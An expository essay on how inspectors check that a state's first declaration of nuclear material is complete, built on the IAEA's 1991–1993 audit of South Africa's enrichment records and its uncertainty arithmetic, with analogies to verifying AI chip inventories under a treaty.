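# Verifying that initial declarations are complete: South Africa, North Korea and AI chip inventories

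## What an initial declaration is and what makes it complete

An initial declaration is the first statement a state makes to a treaty body about the controlled items it holds and the sites where it keeps them. Arms control agreements that rely on inspectors usually begin with one. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors then check the declaration. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how several treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia began in a similar way. Each side reported the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the report with satellites and on-site inspections.

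A state writes its own initial declaration, so it can leave out anything it wants to keep as a secret reserve. South Africa declared its nuclear material in 1991 and North Korea did so in 1992, and checking those declarations gave the IAEA its first serious practice in testing for such omissions. A treaty that limited or monitored AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models, would face the same problem. Baker lists verifying nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the difficulties that AI treaties would plausibly share with nuclear ones.

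### Why an omission differs from a later diversion

After a state makes its declaration, monitoring tracks the declared items. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972) is the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, under which a non-nuclear-weapon state submits all its nuclear material to inspection. Under these agreements, the IAEA builds a single inventory from the state's first declaration and updates it using later reports and its own checks.

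The arithmetic of those checks explains why the starting point matters so much. In its 2022 glossary of safeguards terms the IAEA gives the basic equation for "material unaccounted for", or MUF, over an accounting period:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock inspectors and operators count at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock they count at the end. For sealed, countable items such as fuel assemblies, the answer should be zero. AI chips would be items in this sense. For powders, gases and liquids, a small non-zero answer is normal because nobody can weigh and sample them perfectly.

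If a state declares 100 kg of material and later removes 10 kg for a weapon, then at the next count PB is 100 kg, PE is 90 kg, and MUF is 10 kg, which gives inspectors a discrepancy to investigate. But if a state owned 110 kg on the first day and declared only 100 kg, PB and PE are both 100 kg at every count. MUF stays at zero for as long as the agreement lasts, because the undeclared 10 kg never entered the accounts.

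A state that diverts declared material also has to keep deceiving inspectors at the places they visit. The methods the IAEA lists include falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. A state that omitted the material from its initial declaration needs none of these, but it has to keep the hiding place secret and prevent the history of how it acquired the material from exposing the omission. Much of the inspectors' chance of detecting the omission depends on that history.

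### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors therefore check whether a declaration is both correct and complete. It is correct if what the state declared exists as described, and complete if the state left out nothing it had to declare.

The IAEA did not always distinguish correctness from completeness. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is a series of conversations among former IAEA officials. In it, a participant named as Laura recalls working out the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the offices of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General. The group argued over whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided that "correctness meant if they said they had it, then they did". Completeness, as she remembers it, meant both that the state had no undeclared material or activities and that it had not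 diverted what it had declared. The first part is what matters for an initial declaration, because the state has not yet had time to divert anything it declared.

The argument in Blix's office was reasonable, because a declaration that wrongly claims to list everything is in one sense incorrect. But an inspector tests correctness by checking that the items on the list are in the vault, whereas testing completeness means starting from what is in the country and checking that it is all on the list. A perfect result on the first check is almost no evidence of completeness.

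Completeness also depends on what the agreement covers. Under the IAEA model text, the main procedures begin when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Uranium still in mining or ore processing falls outside them, so a declaration that leaves out a store of ore can still be complete. A state can also ask for exemptions, such as for up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. Any treaty on chips would similarly need to define what it covers, and a vague definition would make completeness impossible to judge.

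### The initial report and the first inspections

The IAEA calls its version of the declaration the initial report. A state must send it within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement enters into force, and the report must describe the state's holdings on the last day of that month. Inspectors then verify the report through what the IAEA model text calls ad hoc inspections. They examine the accounting and operating records, make their own measurements and take samples for analysis. At this stage they may go to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material.

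Routine inspections come later and normally confine inspectors to agreed points inside declared plants. The model text also lets the IAEA request a special inspection when the information a state has supplied, including its explanations, is not adequate for the agency to do its job. Special inspections can give inspectors access to places and information that the other two kinds cannot, and they are the main legal tool for following up a suspected omission.

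For two decades the IAEA hardly looked for omissions, although the law allowed it to. When states negotiated the model text, they considered and rejected a proposal to confine inspection to the material a state had reported. But much else in the text steered inspectors towards the declared plants. The IAEA was to ask for only the minimum of information, make full use of the state's own accounting system, and state its technical conclusion as an amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area. An inspectorate can do all of this well without looking beyond the declared plants. In practice inspectors checked one facility at a time. They watched for secret production inside declared plants, research reactors in particular, but did not search for material elsewhere in the country.

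Special inspections might have filled the gap, but nobody used them. Another participant in the PNNL conversations explains that requesting one meant announcing that the state was under suspicion.

The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme, despite its comprehensive safeguards agreement, put an end to this. Baker judges that a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though he adds that each of these weapons programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked the Director General to verify the completeness of South Africa's inventory. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements to give inspectors wider routine access. A few governments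 still maintain that without the protocol the IAEA has no authority to check completeness. The Board's decisions of 1991 to 1993, which predate the protocol, are strong evidence against that reading.

### Enrichment, plutonium and the significant quantity

The nuclear cases involve two materials and how states make them. Baker notes that acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, which is why the IAEA focuses its accounting on that material.

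Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and about 99.3% uranium-238. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a product with more uranium-235 than the feed and a much larger remainder with less, called the tails. Product that is at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so apart from losses, the amount in the feed must equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the tails. To make 1 kg of uranium at 90%, with tails at 0.3%, a plant needs roughly 224 kg of natural uranium and leaves 223 kg of tails. An inspector who knows the feed and the tails can therefore calculate the product without having seen it. Errors in measuring the tails carry over into that calculation, and an operator has little commercial reason to measure tails carefully.

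Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A reactor makes it when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and then decays, in two steps, into plutonium-239. The plutonium comes out of the reactor mixed with uranium and highly radioactive fission products, and the state has to separate it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Reprocessing leaves waste that preserves traces of what went through the plant.

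To judge how large an omission matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (HEU), 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, and each significant quantity is best taken as roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need about seven to ten days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components, one to three months from irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235.

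### Subtracting the declaration from the true stock

Everything an inspector does about completeness is an attempt to learn one number:

undeclared stock = true stock − declared stock

The initial report gives the declared stock, and the correctness check confirms it. Nobody outside the government knows the true stock. One way to estimate it independently is to calculate a balance, adding up what the state must have produced and imported and subtracting what it exported, used or lost. The difference between this estimate and the declared stock is the discrepancy. The figures in this invented case are kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU.

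| Entry | kg |
|---|---|
| Produced and imported | 1,050 |
| Exported, used or lost | 250 |
| Should remain | 800 |
| Declared, and confirmed by measurement | 770 |
| Discrepancy | 30 |

A discrepancy of 30 kg, though more than one significant quantity, doesn't show that the state is hiding enough material for a bomb. If inspectors can reconstruct past production only to within 50 kg either way, the true stock is between 750 and 850 kg, and the undeclared part could be anything from zero to 80 kg, the upper end being more than three significant quantities. Even if the discrepancy were zero, the same uncertainty would leave room for 50 kg of undeclared material.

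So the precision of the balance determines how small an omission it can reveal, and precision varies widely. For plants in normal operation, the IAEA expects closing a balance to have a standard deviation of about 0.2% for enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store, and errors somewhat larger than these are common. At 1%, a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium between two counts has an uncertainty of 8 kg, one significant quantity. Reconstructing years of production from before any inspector arrived is likely to be harder. The model text requires states to keep records for only five years, so for earlier years inspectors depend on whatever survives. Much of the data also comes from the state, so a balance is independent only where inspectors can check the records against something the state would find hard to forge.

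The other approach is to skip the estimate and look for the hidden items themselves, or traces of them, by inspecting suspect sites, analysing residues and waste, reading documents and interviewing people who worked on the programme. One undeclared container in a warehouse proves that a declaration was incomplete, even if the balance closed. But it does not show how much more there is, and inspectors have to know where to look. Blix told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly and that it would need information, from member states' intelligence services if necessary.

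The two approaches inform each other, since a discrepancy is a reason to search and a find can correct the production estimate. Some evidence serves both. In North Korea, the PNNL participants recall, the plutonium the government presented did not match the waste from the plant that had separated it.

### "No evidence of omission" and "nothing omitted"

When neither approach reveals an omission, inspectors can report that they found no evidence of one. How strongly this suggests that the declaration is complete depends on how likely they were to find an omission if there was one.

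If 20 of 100 states have hidden something, a search that catches half of all omissions and never raises a false alarm will expose 10 states and clear 90. Of those 90, 10 are still hiding something, or 11%. If the search catches nine omissions in ten, only 2 of the 82 cleared states are hiding something, about 2%. If it catches one in ten, the share is 18 of 98, or 18%, barely below the 20% before the search. In all three cases, inspectors would report the same finding for the cleared states, that there was no evidence of omission.

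The IAEA holds that absolute assurance is impossible, so it aims for credible assurance and words its findings accordingly. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reports that the inspection team "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete, after noting the difficulty of evaluating fifteen years of historical data. The IAEA can go further where a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. If a full evaluation finds no indications of diversion or of undeclared material and activities, the agency may draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. This conclusion is still inferred from the absence of such indications, so it deserves as much confidence as the evaluation behind it.

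Many states do not get even that. In a tally from the early 2020s, Hiroshima for Peace lists 72 countries for which the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion and 60 for which it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material. For another 45, which had no additional protocol in force, the agency concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports the same number for 2023. The IAEA also looks for signs of undeclared material in those 45 countries, but its policy is not to report that there is none without the access that the protocol provides.

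## South Africa, 1991 to 1993: auditing the enrichment records

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force on 16 September. Four days later, the IAEA's General Conference asked for a check that South Africa's initial declaration was complete. This was hard because South Africa had been enriching uranium since the 1970s in plants of its own design that the IAEA had never inspected. VERTIC (2021), a London group that studies how to verify treaties, describes the case as the only practical experience of trying to verify how much fissile material an enrichment programme had produced outside international safeguards.

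South Africa had built nuclear weapons, as had long been claimed. It completed six between 1979 and 1989 and made the HEU core for a seventh. All were gun-type devices, a simple design that fires one piece of HEU into another. The government did not admit to the weapons until March 1993, so for the first sixteen months the inspectors were checking its declaration without having been officially told what much of the HEU had been for.

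### The declaration of 30 October 1991

The HEU came from a pilot enrichment plant beside the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) withdrew the first HEU from the plant in January 1978 and stopped making HEU in November 1989. A larger semi-commercial plant, which started up in stages from 1984, made low-enriched uranium for the Koeberg nuclear power station. The AEC built the first bomb, and ARMSCOR, the state arms company, built the rest with HEU from the AEC.

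In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the weapons, melt down the HEU and return it to the AEC, to prepare for joining the NPT. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, recalls that the last HEU came back during the night of 5 to 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement came into force.

South Africa sent its initial report on 30 October. The most detailed account by insiders of what followed is *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), published by the IAEA. According to this paper, the initial report gave the quantities of every type of nuclear material in each plant, with annexes on where the items were. The report included the HEU from the bombs but did not mention its former use. The former inspectors in the PNNL conversations remember this HEU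 as ingots in a safe.

Inspectors spent several months checking that the report was correct. They measured the material, examined the records and had entries corrected, some because they were wrong and others because staff had since recovered more uranium while decontaminating old equipment. Meanwhile, Blix appointed a separate team of senior safeguards officials to judge whether the report was complete.

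### Reconstructing fifteen years of production

The team's main task was to work out how much HEU the pilot plant had made. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. When the team said it needed more, the AEC agreed to add the plant's accounting records and electricity figures, the same kinds of records for the semi-commercial plant, and a history of all imports and movements of nuclear material. Many of these records went back to the mid-1970s, far beyond the required five years. One of the PNNL participants says this was lucky, and that the team could not have assessed completeness otherwise.

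Accounting records show how much uranium entered and left a plant. Operating records show what the plant was doing, such as which separation stages were running and on what feed. The IAEA team compared the two at random across the whole period, and in detail wherever production had fluctuated. This could expose HEU that the AEC had made and then removed from the product register, because records of the feed, running hours and electricity used to make it would still indicate the production unless a forger had altered them all consistently.

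One period that needed explaining began in August 1979, when a runaway reaction between the uranium gas and its hydrogen carrier gas shut the pilot plant down. Stumpf says the plant restarted in April 1980 but produced no HEU until July 1981, fifteen months later. Plants of this type take time to build up their full range of enrichment, but after this one first ran in full, in March 1977, it produced HEU within about ten months. The five-month difference raised the question of whether there had been undeclared production in 1981. Only day-to-day records could settle that, and the team found them consistent with the AEC's account of when the plant had and had not been producing.

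Electricity records provided another check, since a plant that ran longer or harder than its operator admitted would have used more power. But the records began only in 1980, so they did not cover the HEU produced in 1978 and 1979, from which South Africa made its first bomb. The team chose not to use the AEC's own yearly calculations of material unaccounted for. Plant managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment for a proper count, and they lacked instruments to measure the uranium still inside it.

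The team then traced the HEU that left the pilot plant. The AEC had blended some into fuel for Koeberg and turned some into fuel for the SAFARI-1 research reactor. A shortfall at the conversion and fuel plants would have suggested that somebody had removed HEU after it was made. The team found that the HEU in the initial report was consistent with the amounts the AEC said it had sent to these plants.

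Imports were harder to check. South Africa had bought natural uranium abroad as feed for the pilot plant until 1979, and in 1981 it bought low-enriched uranium that was not under safeguards. If the AEC had fed that low-enriched uranium into its enrichment plants, it could have made more HEU than a calculation from natural uranium would suggest. The team looked for signs of this in uranium samples and found none. But the AEC would not identify the suppliers of its unsafeguarded imports, and it withheld the shipping documents. The team therefore could not check South Africa's import figures against the exporters' records, the obvious independent source.

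All this depended on the records being genuine, since a set written entirely at a later date could also agree perfectly. South Africa did not let the inspectors take its records out of the country but gave them some sample documents. According to the PNNL participants, the FBI and agencies from several other countries examined the ink and other features to date the papers, and all arrived at the right dates. One inspector, who reconstructed the plant's history with a hand calculator, says he never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the people who had kept them. Dating the samples is good evidence against a forgery in 1990 or 1991, but it could not reveal whether an operator had written down false figures at the time.

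### Visits to places the IAEA chose

An audit cannot reveal a plant whose records the auditors have never seen, so the team also visited sites. South Africa took the team to several, including the enrichment plants, an abandoned centrifuge project, a laser enrichment laboratory and a waste repository. The IAEA chose others itself, using information from member states, and these visits were more probing. Inspectors took environmental samples there, which can contain traces of nuclear work long after the equipment has been removed.

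One site the team visited was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. A PNNL participant remembers that it took some time to find because the air force had the wrong coordinates. There the team found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA reported no evidence that anyone had used the site to test nuclear explosives.

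That was literally true, since South Africa never carried out a test there. But it had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground tests. Stumpf says South Africa put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987, and the inspectors had almost certainly been standing in that shed.

They also visited Building 5000, an empty building at Pelindaba. Officials said that reactor scientists had once used it for criticality experiments, which test how much nuclear material will sustain a chain reaction. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, South African officials readily let the inspectors into these places but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there. In a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), edited by Sokolski, Jodi Lieberman writes that the AEC instructed its employees to lie to the inspectors. She gives no source, but her claim is consistent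 with the behaviour the inspectors describe.

### The findings of September 1992

The team reported on 4 September 1992 that the pilot plant's records agreed with each other and with South Africa's declared HEU production. It had found nothing missing from the lists of material and facilities. But its uranium-235 balances showed an "apparent discrepancy" at both the pilot and the semi-commercial plant. Von Baeckmann and colleagues say the direction of the discrepancy was consistent with some uranium-235 being missing.

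The IAEA was suspicious of the AEC's bookkeeping. The AEC had accounted for its enriched uranium about as well as inspected plants did at that time, but it had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the tails, which it considered of little value. Lieberman asks whether the poor records were part of a ruse to make HEU production impossible to determine. This seems unlikely, because plant managers in the 1970s would have had to foresee a kind of audit that nobody had yet attempted, and then leave intact the operating records that could expose them.

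American intelligence agencies also disagreed about the declared HEU. Lieberman quotes declassified memos in which the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the CIA's doubts. On 26 August 1992, nine days before the IAEA reported, the bureau wrote that some information suggested the declaration was honest and some suggested cheating, and that there was no basis yet to think cheating was more likely.

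### After de Klerk's disclosure

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and had since dismantled them. Two members of the IAEA team were at Pelindaba that day, trying to explain the discrepancies, and von Baeckmann and colleagues say the timing was not a coincidence. The two team members visited the main weapons facilities the next day.

The IAEA reinforced the team with weapons experts and asked it to confirm that the programme had ended and that all its nuclear material was under safeguards. Much of the paperwork was already gone, because on 17 March de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They had finished by 23 March, the day before his speech. Lieberman puts the number of documents destroyed at more than 12,000.

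Enough records survived for the inspectors to check whether ARMSCOR had returned all the HEU it received from the AEC for the bombs, which they had been unable to do in 1992. They could now compare the two organisations' records of the transfers, together with ARMSCOR's records of removing the HEU components from the weapons. If ARMSCOR had kept the core of one bomb, the records should have shown more HEU going out than coming back. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes from this audit that all the HEU had been returned and was under safeguards when the agreement came into force.

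The inspectors had much less evidence for natural and depleted uranium. South Africa said that neither the AEC nor ARMSCOR had recorded how much of it went to the weapons programme, because both treated it as ordinary metal. The inspectors could verify only the material that the programme returned. Natural and depleted uranium cannot serve as the core of a bomb without enrichment, so this gap matters much less than a missing core would. The IAEA accordingly worded its finding with care, saying it had no indication that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for.

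The team also examined the weapons' surviving parts. Perricos and a colleague who understood Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault matching the numbers on these parts with the records of each bomb. The check tested whether South Africa had correctly declared the number and type of its weapons, which affects how much HEU should have been recovered. It tested the uranium account only indirectly, because the parts were not nuclear material.

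### What reduced the discrepancy

Meanwhile the team had returned to the enrichment records. It made four more visits between the two reports, giving priority to the pilot plant's HEU. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that clarifications from AEC officials and a detailed second look at the records, including those from shutdowns, had substantially reduced the discrepancy. The remaining gap was within the uncertainty the IAEA would expect in such data. Von Baeckmann and colleagues say the records of HEU recovered from the plant after it closed were particularly important.

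The team also estimated how much HEU the plant could have produced. It used thousands of operating records to establish, day by day, how many separation units were working, what feed they received and what came out. AEC technical reports described chemical losses, peculiar to the plant's process, that had lowered its output. This estimate complements the balance because it depends less on the poorly measured tails. It was consistent with the amount of HEU declared in the initial report.

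In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives another reason for the IAEA's 1993 conclusion, the "tallying up" of previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. If that were right, South Africa's initial declaration would have been incomplete because it left out bomb material.

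The IAEA's reports contradict this. According to the IAEA, the weapons HEU was back at the AEC and under safeguards by 16 September 1991, six weeks before South Africa sent the initial report. The IAEA also found the amount in the initial report, without later additions, consistent with the plant's capacity, which would be unlikely if the report had omitted the HEU from six bombs. Heinonen may have been thinking of the HEU recovered from the closed plant, or may have meant that South Africa had not reported what the HEU was used for. In either case, the explanation in the 1993 report still holds.

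### A complete stock with an incomplete history

The September 1992 finding was still correct after South Africa admitted six months later that it had built six bombs. The inspectors had been checking whether the list left out any nuclear material, and it included the material from the bombs.

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to say more. He reasons that the NPT applies only from the day a state joins, and that the General Conference had asked about material and facilities, not about programmes that had already ended. The government considered announcing the weapons when it joined but decided not to. Heinonen, in his chapter of Sokolski's book, writes that the initial report omitted the weapons-related side of the programme, including the conversion of HEU into metal and weapon components. The report did omit this history, but that doesn't make its inventory incomplete. Von Baeckmann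 and colleagues agree with Stumpf that South Africa did not have to state what its HEU had been for.

Even so, the missing history weakened the check of the stock. The IAEA's list of places the team had visited by September 1992 did not include the Circle, ARMSCOR's main weapons site. It was about 15 km from Pelindaba and contained the vaults where the six bombs had been stored. If a core had still been there in 1992, the team would have had no particular reason to look for it and no ARMSCOR records to show that it was missing from the declaration. The IAEA would still have reported "no evidence" of an omission. The 1993 conclusion deserves more confidence because by then the inspectors knew where the HEU had been.

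South Africa declared all its HEU, which was far more than its research reactor needed. Von Baeckmann and colleagues write that the IAEA could have inferred from this that much of the HEU came from an abandoned weapons programme. In the PNNL conversations, a participant named as Demetrius, evidently Perricos, says he was relieved when de Klerk disclosed the programme, because otherwise the IAEA would have had to do so.

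### Tails, waste drums and the broader conclusion

The discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant was still unresolved in September 1993. The inspectors gave it lower priority because the plant made only low-enriched uranium. They eventually reconstructed the plant's operation day by day and found a period in which the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounting records did. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, the accounts contained nominal values, which staff had assumed rather than measured. Samples from the stored tails confirmed that the operating records were more accurate. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy, and no hidden uranium was involved.

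Uranium had also ended up in waste. The PNNL participants describe thousands of drums on a hill, containing filters, scrap and uranium deposits of various enrichments. The inspectors wanted to estimate the total roughly by measuring some of the drums, since the uranium in them would otherwise appear to be missing. A proper random sample meant reaching drums in the back rows, and there were cobras and pythons among the drums. The participants do not say how precise the estimate was.

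Von Baeckmann and colleagues concluded in 1995 that there was no reason to think the original inventory was incomplete, though some uncertainty remained. South Africa adopted the additional protocol in 2002. The IAEA did not draw the broader conclusion for the country until nearly two decades after the initial report. It did so in its safeguards statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center summary, though the book version of the same chapter gives 2011.

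### How far the result depended on cooperation

Kelley (2023), who took part in the weapons inspections, stresses in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* how much trust the South Africans enjoyed. The government issued a standing invitation to the IAEA. The PNNL participants recall a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace", but Stumpf's quotation of the offer includes the words "within reason". The IAEA said in both its reports that the team had been able to visit every place it asked to see.

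The investigation would have been much less informative without this cooperation. If South Africa had kept only the required five years of records, the team could have traced only about the last three of the pilot plant's twelve years of HEU production. The IAEA would probably have needed a special inspection to enter Vastrap without an invitation. Even with the government willing, the work took 21 months by Stumpf's count. He complains that international pressure during the investigation was unnecessary and might have derailed the process in other circumstances.

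The cooperation was also selective. South Africa gave the inspectors its production records but hid the weapons programme from them for sixteen months, and it never gave them the shipping documents. Lieberman adds that former staff had signed secrecy agreements and could fear losing their severance money if they said too much. These are good reasons not to rely on interviews or official assurances, but they cast less doubt on the HEU result, because it rested mainly on old records that outside laboratories had dated and on uranium that the inspectors measured themselves. Still, South Africa wanted the audit to succeed and, as far as anyone has established, had no HEU to hide. A government hiding a weapon core would have had every reason to claim that its older records were lost.

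Some of the evidence no longer exists. The PNNL participants recall that when the inspectors had finished with the weapons records, they and the South Africans took them into the desert by the truckload and burned them so that nobody could use them to rebuild the bombs. Perricos's notes went into a safe in Blix's office, and he no longer knows what became of them. The IAEA received copies of several thousand operating records from the pilot plant, so it could in principle repeat that part of the audit. The first lesson Kelley lists is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible.

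## How much uranium South Africa's accounts could have concealed

In September 1993 the IAEA found that the pilot plant's uranium-235 balance was "consistent with" its feed, but it did not publish the remaining discrepancy or a margin of error. South African officials would not publish the amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) because all of it was in one store. Cochran (1994), of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made outside estimates in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. He took most of his inputs from a talk that Stumpf gave in Washington in July 1993. His figures can be used to calculate how large an omission could have gone undetected in the balance.

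### Two balance equations

The pilot plant turned natural uranium into HEU, low-enriched uranium and tails. Let F, H, L and T be the kilograms of feed, HEU, low-enriched uranium and tails, and let f, h, l and t be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. If the plant loses nothing, total uranium and uranium-235 must both balance:

F = H + L + T

f×F = h×H + l×L + t×T

Substituting the first equation into the second removes the feed and gives the uranium-235 that the HEU should contain:

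h×H = [h ÷ (h − f)] × [(f − t)×T − (l − f)×L]

The term (f − t)×T is the uranium-235 that the plant extracted from the uranium that became tails. The feed was 0.711% uranium-235 and the tails averaged 0.456%, so the plant extracted about 2.55 kg of uranium-235 for each tonne of tails. Cochran puts the tails at 370,643 kg but does not name his source. With that figure, the total is 945 kg of uranium-235.

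Not all of the tails came from producing HEU for weapons. Cochran subtracted about 37,000 kg from the two start-up periods, when the plant was filling with partly enriched uranium and yielding no product. He also subtracted 14,000 kg for SAFARI-1 fuel and 25,000 kg for Koeberg fuel. The remaining 295,000 kg correspond to 758 kg of uranium-235, or 843 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

### Why the tails dominate the error

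The AEC put the standard deviation of the tails' average uranium-235 content at 0.071 percentage points. An error in that average changes the calculated HEU by the error times the mass of the tails:

standard deviation of h×H ≈ 370,643 kg × 0.00071 = 263 kg

The factor h ÷ (h − f) adds less than 1%. The usual 95% margin of two standard deviations is therefore about 526 kg of uranium-235, or 21 significant quantities. The AEC had announced the same amount, which suggests that the tails figure is about right.

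Subtraction magnifies the error because the calculation depends on the difference between the uranium-235 content of the feed and that of the tails, which is only 0.255 percentage points. The standard deviation is 15.6% of the tails' uranium-235 content, but 28% of that difference and 35% of the 758 kg in the HEU. A balance of AI chips would have the same weakness wherever it subtracted one large, poorly counted flow from another.

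An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the tails' average uranium-235 content changes the estimate by 37 kg, or one and a half significant quantities. Other errors matter much less. A 1% error in measuring the HEU changes it by about 7 kg of uranium-235, and even a 10% error in the weight of all the tails would change it by only 95 kg.

The tails' uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life, and staff had filled each cylinder in layers, typically five or six. Stumpf says nobody had mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer could differ a good deal from the cylinder's average. He also says the tails held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Calculated from Cochran's inputs, the tails held about 1,690 kg of uranium-235.

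The abstract of Cochran's article gives two standard deviations as 256 kg, but his equation gives 526 kg, or 263 kg for one. The 256 may be 526 with its first two digits swapped. He estimates that South Africa had 735 ± 53 kg of 90% HEU on hand. The 53 kg comes from his uncertainty about how many tails to set aside, plus a little for the discrepancy. It leaves out the error in the tails' uranium-235 content, which has a standard deviation of about 290 kg in the same units. An earlier draft of the article, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1993), gave a margin of 24 kg. The margin more than doubled mainly because Cochran revised his assumptions about the start-up periods.

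### The discrepancy Cochran inferred

South Africa did not publish the gap between the calculated and the declared HEU. The AEC said only that 526 kg was more than five times the "actual discrepancy". Cochran reasoned that the discrepancy was below 105 kg, and probably above 88 kg because the AEC would otherwise have said "more than six times". The lower bound is a guess based on the AEC's wording, and Cochran concedes that the discrepancy could be smaller.

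He also assumed that the declared HEU fell short of the calculated amount, since an excess would hardly have worried anyone.

A shortfall of 88 to 105 kg is about four significant quantities, but only 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. If South Africa had kept honest accounts and the errors followed a normal distribution, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in ten. An average tails content of 0.48% instead of 0.456% would eliminate the shortfall. These numbers are consistent with the AEC's position that the missing uranium-235 was "in the tails".

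The figures are also consistent with two hidden bomb cores. Cochran points out that a better measurement of the tails could just as easily have widened the discrepancy as narrowed it. But his figures date from July 1993, and two months later the IAEA reported that it had substantially reduced the discrepancy.

### Uranium produced and uranium on hand

Two decades later, *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gave a much more detailed breakdown. The table compares Albright's figures with the 1994 estimates. Some of the uranium-235 totals are calculated from his masses and enrichments.

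| | Calculated from the tails, 1994 | Compiled in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| HEU produced | 843 kg at 90% and 80 kg at 45% | 993 kg, averaging 68% |
| Uranium-235 in the HEU produced | 794 kg | 677 kg |
| HEU on hand in 1991 | 735 kg at 90% | over 800 kg, averaging about 70% |
| Uranium-235 in the HEU on hand | 662 kg | about 570 kg |

Albright's estimate includes more HEU but less uranium-235 than Cochran's, because much of what the plant made was well below weapon grade. Most of the difference in uranium-235 is the discrepancy that Cochran inferred. Subtracting it from his 794 kg leaves about 698 kg, within 3% of Albright's total. This is a good check on the 1994 arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that the declaration was complete, since the later figures seem to rest on South Africa's own accounts.

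The comparison also shows that Cochran's figure for HEU on hand is closer to a figure for declared production. By September 1991 the AEC had blended 169 kg of HEU, containing 111 kg of uranium-235, into fuel for power reactors. That HEU counts toward production but was no longer in the store.

Cochran calculated that 735 kg of 90% HEU would have been enough for 12 bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, although South Africa said it had barely enough for six. He suspected that the excess was less enriched than the weapons required, and Albright's breakdown supports this. The weapons programme received only 478 kg of HEU, with an average enrichment of 87.4%. Of this, 385 kg was in seven cores, 88 kg became scrap for recycling, and about 6 kg was lost. Each core therefore contained about 55 kg of HEU, of which about 48 kg was uranium-235.

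South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced and used about 921 kg of HEU. Albright's total is 72 kg higher because staff later recovered or measured HEU in scrap, filters and other residues, and revised some estimates. The additional 72 kg contained about 30 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. The first declaration therefore seems to have missed enough to matter to the IAEA, even though nobody is known to have hidden anything. If this material was not yet in the AEC's balance in July 1993, it would explain about a third of the discrepancy. Measurements of the waste drums later added more HEU, which Albright leaves out of his totals because he thinks the amount was relatively small.

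### What "consistent with" can mean

A declaration is statistically consistent with a balance if measurement error could plausibly explain the gap between them. Less accurate measurements therefore allow a larger gap. With a discrepancy of roughly 97 kg and a margin of error of 526 kg, the undeclared stock could have been anything from zero to about 620 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 13 South African cores.

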